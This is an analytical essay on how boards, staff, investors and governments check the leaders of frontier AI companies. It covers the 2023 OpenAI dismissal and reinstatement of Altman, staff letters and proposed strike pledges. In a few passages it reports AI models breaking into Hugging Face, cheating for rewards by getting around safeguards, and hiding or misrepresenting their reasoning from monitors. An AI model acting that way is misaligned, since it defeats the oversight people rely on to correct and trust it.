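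When Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

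The dismissal fits a prediction of Aghion and Tirole's model, that boards overrule leaders mainly when directors have information that did not come from the leader. The directors had information from two of the chief executive's most senior colleagues.

### Friday to Tuesday

In an announcement published on the Friday, the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job and report to her. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three researchers were also leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI.

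Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed without him, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, in even more direct words, that it would be consistent.

The directors also spoke to Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If the merger had gone ahead, Dario Amodei would probably have replaced Altman as OpenAI's chief executive.

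On Sunday night Sutskever told staff that Altman would definitely not be coming back, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Murati wanted Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI department at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to follow the two men there unless the directors resigned and reinstated them. Staff wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", Silicon Republic reported. According to Mobile World Live, they also asked for Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board that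 summer, as new independent directors.

About 500 people had signed the letter at first, and more than 700 had by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts the total at the end of Monday at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

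D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out into Tuesday. Late that night the two sides agreed that Altman and Brockman would return to their jobs. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former American treasury secretary, joined him. The old directors won some concessions, as neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at this stage, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

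### What the directors had against Altman

Nobody seriously disputes that sequence of events, but people disagree about whether Altman had misled the board and whether concerns about safety led to his dismissal.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct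 "did not mandate removal".

Some coverage went further than the published summary. Good Morning America reported a finding that the removal "wasn't warranted", but the summary leaves open the possibility that the chief executive's conduct justified dismissal without requiring it.

The summary has two weaknesses. OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the directors who commissioned it, Taylor and Summers, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, however, said under oath that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The summary's finding on safety also has support from Shear, whom the old board had chosen. He wrote on his first day that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. An early report in Fortune (2023), based on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, traced the dismissal to an argument between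 Altman and Sutskever over how fast to commercialise AI. Shear's statement makes that account look at best incomplete.

In a May 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company, and in some cases lying outright. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper he disliked.

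She and McCauley wrote in The Economist the same month that senior staff had privately complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying". They concluded that a company like OpenAI could not be relied on to govern itself under the pressure of profit. In video testimony at the trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press).

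Other witnesses confirmed some of this. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication to the board. She is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, so its managers may have thought it too small to mention.

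Murati's evidence is more serious for anyone interested in pauses. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo. But he admitted in his deposition that he had relied entirely on Murati. He had not spoken to the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed it, though at the time he had thought he knew. He said no later facts had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

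Murati's testimony can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding. The directors may have concluded that they could not trust Altman to tell them if an OpenAI product was dangerous, even if they did not think any was. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this corresponds to a lower estimate of *α*, which measures how closely his aims matched theirs. A lower estimate gives a board reason to investigate more or to replace the chief executive, even when nothing has gone wrong.

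Altman denies the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified. Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati now runs a competing company. Sutskever's evidence is the most credible in this respect, because it could have damaged OpenAI while he held a stake in it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the stake was worth about $7 billion.

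The trial did not settle the question, although the court heard a great deal of testimony about Altman's honesty. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit mission and wanted the court to remove Altman, among other things. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. An antitrust question remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Musk promised to appeal.

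### Why the legal power to dismiss him failed

The directors had formal authority over who ran OpenAI, and WilmerHale confirmed that they used it lawfully. They also had information, and in Aghion and Tirole's model the two together should have been enough for them to get their way. But the model assumes that once somebody with authority has chosen a project, other people carry it out, and OpenAI's staff could refuse.

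OpenAI's value lay mainly in a few hundred people who understood its models, and any rival would have hired them. The employees had no formal say over the chief executive, but because they could leave together, they decided in practice whether Shear would have a company to run. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

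Whether employees would carry out a threat like this depends on what each expects the others to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee values a job at an intact OpenAI at 10, a job at an OpenAI that most colleagues have left at 2, and the best job elsewhere at 3. If *q* is the probability that most colleagues stay, staying is worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*). This is more than 3 whenever *q* is above 12.5%, so almost all employees would stay unless they thought a mass exit was nearly certain.

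Suppose Microsoft offers to hire the whole team, and the job is worth 6. The employee then stays only if *q* is above 50%. Staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of positions, and everyone could see the number of signatures rising, so a high *q* was very hard to believe. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its models, so the team could have continued much the same work there.

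Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and could not have voted to keep Altman, but it had power because it could make the directors' decision worthless. It may have preferred not to use that power, since South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft would not oppose Altman's return. Murati was in close touch with Nadella throughout and called him a "voice of reason", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

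At the time of the dismissal, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from OpenAI's staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. The independent directors owned no shares, so they were free of this financial pressure, as independent directors are supposed to be. But this also meant that they had no money at stake in the decision while many of their employees stood to lose a fortune, which was a poor basis for asking the staff to trust them.

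The board explained very little. Like an uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, the staff had to accept or reject a decision without seeing the evidence, and they backed the person whose aims they thought they knew. The directors had documents that others could have checked, but publishing them would have exposed the people who had supplied them, including Murati. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, although she had provided much of their case herself.

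It is hard to say which of the four mattered most, because they arrived together. The 97% figure probably overstates the staff's loyalty to Altman. Nobody had to carry out the threat, and by Monday evening an employee who expected him back had good reason to sign. The first 500 or so signatures are better evidence because the outcome was less clear at that point, and they already represented about two-thirds of the company.

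Hamdani and Kastiel's idea of the superstar chief executive fits the episode well. Altman owned no meaningful stake in OpenAI and had lost every formal power by Friday evening, but employees and investors still believed the company was worth far less without him. The big investors wanted him back and he returned without any votes, whereas the founders of Uber and WeWork had left despite their votes when big investors wanted them out.

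### Would a better-prepared board have held?

One could instead blame the directors for handling the dismissal badly, and conclude that the case shows little about boards in general. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". In his memo he suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know of any such conversations, and it had not occurred to him to question those people himself. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". In its announcement, the board promised a seamless transition under Murati, but by the weekend she was trying to bring Altman back. She later blamed the directors' handling of the dismissal for "complete and utter chaos".

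A more experienced board could have asked an outside lawyer to verify the memo, put the allegations to Altman, agreed on a successor whom the staff respected, called Nadella in advance, and waited until the share sale had closed. Such a board would quite plausibly have won. Even the three remaining directors held out for a day after almost the entire company had turned against them.

The first difficulty with this reading is that more preparation would have taken time and required telling more people, and the directors might have lost their majority as a result. They had exactly the four votes they needed. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the other three would no longer have had a majority. Haste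 and secrecy contributed to the dismissal's failure, but the directors might not have been able to dismiss Altman without them.

The second difficulty is that the two people who knew the evidence best both changed sides. Murati testified that Altman had deceived her, but that she still wanted him as chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever wrote the memo and voted for the dismissal, then signed the letter against it three days later because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. If these two turned against the dismissal despite knowing the board's reasons, a full explanation might not have persuaded several hundred colleagues who had less information and the same worries.

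A better succession plan would probably have helped the board more than a clearer case against Altman. The evidence against him concerned how he treated directors and executives, which many employees could see as someone else's problem. Employees needed a believable account of who would run OpenAI next, but the board named two different interim chief executives in three days.

OpenAI's later changes to its board did more to address the directors' inexperience than their lack of independent information. In March 2024 Altman regained his seat, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who had all held senior posts at large organisations, joined the board. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, extra board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Microsoft received a non-voting seat, which it gave up in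 July 2024. Of these changes, only the hotline gives directors information that does not pass through the chief executive. The safety committee gained the power to halt a release later, in the 2025 restructuring.

### From a dismissal to a pause

The dismissal was an override, not a pause. The directors did not try to stop a model or a training run, and if WilmerHale is right, they were not unhappy with the pace of development. The employees and investors who reversed the dismissal were doing what Altman wanted, so their action is evidence of his dominance, though of an unusual kind. He prevailed over his board because several hundred people chose to support him, which he could not have ordered them to do.

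That support might not carry over to a dispute about safety. If a board refuses to release a model rather than dismissing the chief executive, employees keep their leader, their jobs and, in most cases, the value of their shares, so it is difficult to imagine 747 of them threatening to resign over a six-week delay. Researchers can also judge safety test results for themselves, which they could not do with allegations about private conversations, and some of them may have raised the alarm.

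But a refusal works only if the chief executive obeys it, and the directors' last resort if he does not is to dismiss him. Since 2023 both sides have known that a dismissal can be reversed, though the threat still has some force. Suppose a chief executive would lose ten times as much by being dismissed for good as he would gain by defying the board. He should then obey if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the directors would permanently remove him. A leader who thinks he is as hard to replace as Altman proved to be could put the chance lower than that, particularly if his staff and investors also want the release.

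The directors also have to believe in the threat. Three of the four who voted against Altman lost their seats within the week, and any director considering another attempt will know that. Toner's remark about the mission hurt her side badly with the staff, but a board that would never accept the loss of the company cannot credibly refuse a model the company depends on. When asked whether he had agreed with her, Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

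## Staff, investors and governments as a check on AI leaders

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had to reinstate him because their employees could leave. People outside the boardroom can therefore determine what a leader is able to do. Employees can refuse to do the work, investors can withhold money, and governments can prohibit certain actions. Since 2018, employees and governments have each forced an AI company's leaders to act against their wishes, but the pressure has not always been for more caution.

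### Google's staff and Project Maven

In 2017 Google took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Pichai and Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, wanted the work partly because it could lead to much larger defence contracts. After Google's role became widely known in early 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year, and a week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

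Staff overrode Google's leaders in this case, but the decision cost the company little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and Alphabet's revenue had been about $110 billion the year before. Google also finished the work it had agreed to do, and the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

The Google staff's victory did not last either. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that it and Amazon share with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons. It announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The engineer, Sofia Liguori, had helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office that February. She stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday,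 and resigned in October, having concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

In 2018 the signatories changed one decision and got a promise about future ones. Nobody outside management could enforce the promise, so management was free to withdraw it once the staff were less united.

### The departures from OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

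Altman's main response was a new Safety and Security Committee, which he led with three other directors. The blog post announcing it also disclosed that OpenAI was already training its next frontier model (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). As far as outsiders could see, then, the departures did not stop or slow a training run. In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. That change mattered later because the committee can now halt a release.

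The same departures led to a quick change on a different issue. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When Vox, a news site, reported this in May 2024, Altman apologised and the company dropped the practice. The grievance was specific, affected every employee's money, and cost OpenAI very little to fix. Leike's complaint was about priorities, and a chief executive can respond to that kind of complaint by setting up a committee without changing the priorities.

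Some staff who resign join or start rival companies. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. If the most worried staff are the most likely to leave, each departure makes the remaining staff slightly less likely to object to the next model. It may also make a rival more cautious, which would partly offset this effect.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but not Altman.

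The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than panic in a crisis.

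The letter did not override the leaders of Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause, and Amodei signed the letter. Altman's podcast remark about slowing development came out the same day as the letter. He then told reporters that he had discussed this with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes the help to OpenAI's researchers, which could mean anything from official drafting to a few employees' suggestions. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies only after it went live.

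The letter seems to have given leaders a justification for what they already wanted to do more than it pressured them to change course. A leader who wanted to slow down could now tell investors that his best researchers agreed, while one who did not could point out that the signatories described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone and addressed their request to Washington.

Meta is the better test of whether staff can check a leader, because its signatories and Zuckerberg disagreed. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, along with about 60 colleagues. The day it came out, Zuckerberg argued for making "personal superintelligence" widely available as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Meta declined to comment on the letter for *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), and in September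 Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown. On this evidence, the letter had the least effect at Meta, where the signatories most needed to change their leader's mind.

The number of signatures may partly reflect the leaders' own views. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces Andrew Trask's count, which compares the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

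| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic hires people who worry about these risks, so one would expect it to come first, but it is also easier to sign a letter that your chief executive has signed. In the voting model, colleagues who copy the leader add nothing to his judgement, and the same is true of employees who sign only because he did. A plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, even though the letter asked so little of their employers.

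The letter could still have changed a decision without changing anybody's estimate of the danger. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In the pause model, a leader who sees a 75% chance that a rival will continue pauses only if he puts the danger above about 31%. If he sees that the rival's chief scientist has signed and lowers that chance to 50%, his threshold falls to about 18%. Six weeks later Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman agreed within hours, which fits this mechanism but fits several others equally well.

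### A resignation in September and anonymous warnings in November

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Irish Times, 2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen employees, describes staff at several companies pressing executives to pause development. In a staff meeting that week Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that Saturday.

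The order of events suggests that Coxon's resignation somewhat affected the timing but probably did little to change the leaders' opinions. Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Both leaders also made it a condition that rivals slow down too, which many of the worried staff did not.

By November the disagreement was sharper. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profit first, and several said executives were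 out of touch with the severity of the risks.

Two technical problems led to this. More capable models find more ways to cheat for rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around their safeguards. Researchers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent that reasoning.

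Neither company conceded the point. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining a model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei told the public about the six-week delay. The delay came before the article, so the article did not cause it, though the unease the article describes may have contributed. Mills' sources are anonymous, and "many" employees could be a small fraction of either company.

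The staff had no single demand that a leader could accept or refuse. One proposal under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, that does not make the models safe. It would also give the leader more power, because outsiders could not see the models and the leader would have the most say over how they were used. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) complains that release decisions already rest with chief executives who have enormous financial conflicts of interest. Most of their employees also own shares, so they have some of the same conflict.

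### Attorneys general against OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to free its commercial company from the non-profit's control. Altman wanted a conventional structure because investors were reluctant to provide enough money without one. SoftBank, which led a funding round in March 2025, could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

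Former employees objected to OpenAI's restructuring plan but had little power to stop it. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to submit their views in Musk's lawsuit. Less than two weeks later, Fortune reported, ex-employees joined academics, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in an open letter against the plan. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, did have the power to stop it. An attorney general can go to court if a charity gives away its assets or abandons its purpose, and investors cannot vote to block the case.

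On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. It said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general, neither of whom had sued. Altman still got much of what he wanted, since the commercial company became a public benefit corporation and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, but he gave up the central feature of the December plan. The safety committee's written power to halt a release also came out of these negotiations, in October. The dispute over charity law has therefore probably constrained Altman on future releases more than the resignations of his safety staff did.

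### Anthropic's refusal of the defence department

Anthropic had a contract with the American defence department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that the department be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei wanted to keep two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

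Amodei refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth went ahead with the label. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued. An appeals court in Washington declined to do the same in a parallel case in April.

This dispute was about how a customer could use a model rather than whether to pause, but it is the closest the record comes to a natural test of whether a different leader would decide differently. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. Altman said that OpenAI held to the same two limits, but critics said the agreement's wording could allow any lawful use. After protests, including from staff, the company tightened the language on surveillance. The two leaders faced the same customer in the same week and behaved differently, though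 the difference was smaller than it first appeared.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, which their own government opposed. They hoped their own leaders would follow Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's staff also broadly supported him, which made it easier for him to refuse the government. He might have found it much harder if his researchers had threatened to leave over the lost contract.

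### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, released only days before, and its sister model Mythos 5 to comply with an order. Customers lost access to both for about 18 days. To outsiders, the withdrawal could look like a voluntary pause on safety grounds.

The White House imposed export controls on the two models on Friday 12 June, according to *AI #173*, a commentator's weekly review. Officials said they acted because they had heard from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They telephoned Amodei before imposing the controls. He explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model, and they complained that he was not taking the matter seriously. Anthropic representatives met officials in Washington the following Monday.

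The suspension clearly overrode a leader's decision to release, and that leader had stated the highest odds of disaster of any of the seven. The evidence for the suspension looks thin. According to *AI #173*, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix a piece of code, which could reveal weaknesses to someone who wanted to exploit them. Older models from Anthropic and OpenAI easily found the same weaknesses. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem first, but the commentator thought that was impossible without ruining Fable's ability to write secure code.

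The order could have been partly a reprisal, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. But Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because the model showed similar capabilities. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, so hostility to Amodei cannot be the whole explanation.

Governments can stop a released model faster than a company's staff can. The White House stopped one in an evening, while an employee who thinks a released model is dangerous has to persuade hundreds of colleagues. But the White House acted without a published standard, and without such a standard a government can withdraw a model on weak evidence or leave a model available despite strong evidence that it is dangerous.

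### Investors and commercial partners

There is no well-known case of an investor or partner forcing a frontier AI company to pause for safety or to release a model its leader wanted to hold back. Private pressure would leave little trace, so this is weak evidence that such pressure never happens.

Amazon's part in the Fable suspension comes closest to an investor acting as a check on an AI company's leaders. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. If the account in *AI #173* is right, Amazon's report to officials led to the model's withdrawal. But the account doesn't show that Amazon asked for a shutdown, and Amazon stood to lose from one because it sells Claude.

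In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of its Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, on users in India before a safety board shared by the two companies had approved the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed this to The New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft later acknowledged it. Microsoft had its own access to the model and did not need to pressure OpenAI, so a pause by OpenAI's leader might not stop a partner that already has a copy.

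Investors mostly influence leaders in advance, through the conditions they attach to funding. SoftBank's terms pushed OpenAI towards a restructuring that Altman already wanted, and venture capitalists' deals with founders often have a similar effect. An investor who thought a release too risky could refuse to fund the next round, but that would affect the company only months later, and a company with revenue growing as fast as Anthropic's could probably find another investor.

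### When objectors get their way

The successful objectors had different advantages.

| Objectors | Hard to replace | Acted together | Specific demand | Legal power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, Maven, 2018 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI staff, for Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The board reinstated him |
| OpenAI safety staff, 2024 | Partly | No | No | No | A new committee, no visible delay |
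| Google staff, Nimbus, 2024 | No | A small group | Yes | No | Google fired them |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the government | No | Two companies endorsed it |
| Two attorneys general, 2025 | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI partly retreated |
| Defence department, 2026 | No | Not relevant | Yes | Disputed | Amodei refused |
| White House, Fable 5, 2026 | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Anthropic complied |

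Legal power was the most reliable advantage, and the attorneys general did not have to use theirs. Staff had no such power, so they needed to be numerous, valuable to the company and united behind one demand it could meet immediately. Even then, it helped if the demand was cheap to meet. Google gave up a small contract but later kept a large one, and a long halt to training would cost a frontier company far more than losing either.

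These eight cases all made the news, so they over-represent open conflict. A safety team that privately talks a chief executive out of a release has checked him just as effectively, but no one outside the company hears of it.

Staff pressure has helped leaders as well as constrained them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees helped Altman defeat his board in 2023 to protect their company, while Google's employees defeated Pichai on Maven to protect their idea of what Google should do. So staff pressure will delay a model only when enough employees want the delay more than they want their company to beat its competitors.

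### A pledge to stop work together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on a discussion forum, suggests making that power more formal with a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, work only on safety, or walk out. A website would verify who they were, publish running totals for each company without naming it, and keep the researchers' names secret unless the condition was met.

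A conditional pledge means that nobody has to stop work first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher values a joint stoppage at 5 and carrying on at 0, and would lose 10 if she stopped almost alone. Without the pledge, she should stop only if she thinks the chance of others joining her is above two-thirds. Signing the pledge avoids that risk, because it never requires her to stop alone.

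That depends on secrecy. If there is a 5% chance that her employer finds out, and she would again lose 10 if it did, her average loss from signing is 0.5. Signing is then worthwhile only if the pledge has more than a 10% chance of taking effect. The proposal lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, all seven would do so 21% of the time. If the two Chinese companies each had only a 20% chance, the chance of all seven reaching *N* would be about 1%, and she should not sign. Requiring all seven to reach *N* protects the signatories, but it lets the staff of any one company block the stoppage.

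The proposal acknowledges several of these difficulties. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. There is probably no risk-free way to check that somebody works at a company without the company noticing. Dropping the Chinese companies would make the pledge easier to trigger, but American researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of giving China the lead.

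How serious that fear is depends on how long the stoppage lasts. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, suggests a strike of two weeks to a month, during which researchers would lobby for an international agreement. He argues that the American lead is long enough to allow this. A commenter's figures partly support him, putting the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, about six months behind the best American one. American rivals are closer to the leaders. Another commenter, replying to the pledge proposal, estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind, and that a year-long stoppage would therefore need people from xAI to take part.

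American labour law would protect strikers only in part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, two or more employees acting together over working conditions have some protection, even without a formal union. A strike over safety staffing or whistleblower protection might qualify. A strike to prevent human extinction probably would not, although firing dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each would still hurt the company. Employees who act alone are much more exposed. According to Astral Codex Ten, in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers over a leak, and the accusations were probably false.

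Organised staff might be able to coordinate a slowdown between rival companies when their leaders can't. Antitrust law makes executives nervous about agreeing with rivals to slow down, but agreements between groups of workers get less scrutiny. For example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic could each refuse to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, on condition that the others also refused. If both chief executives privately welcomed this, the refusal would give them cover for slowing down, and a court might treat it as a disguised agreement between the companies.

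All of these plans become less effective with time. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its code, and the less a company needs its researchers, the less a walkout would hurt it. One commenter on the pledge proposal suggested that progress may already depend more on computing power and data than on people. The proposal's author replied that the companies still need their researchers, but accepted that the chance to have a major impact may be disappearing.

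The effect of a strike also depends on who would walk out. About a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed a letter that required no sacrifice, and presumably fewer would give up a salary. Those who did would tend to be the most worried, including many of the people who test models for dangerous behaviour. Abu Baker thinks that even a strike by safety staff alone would slow the companies down, because they cannot make full use of models they cannot control. If he is wrong, training would continue while the people who check the models were on strike.

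## The record of pauses and withheld models, 2022 to 2026

Company managers ordered nearly all the publicly known pauses, and the US government ordered the rest. No employee strike has yet stopped a frontier model. Enough is public about seventeen cases since 2022 to compare them.

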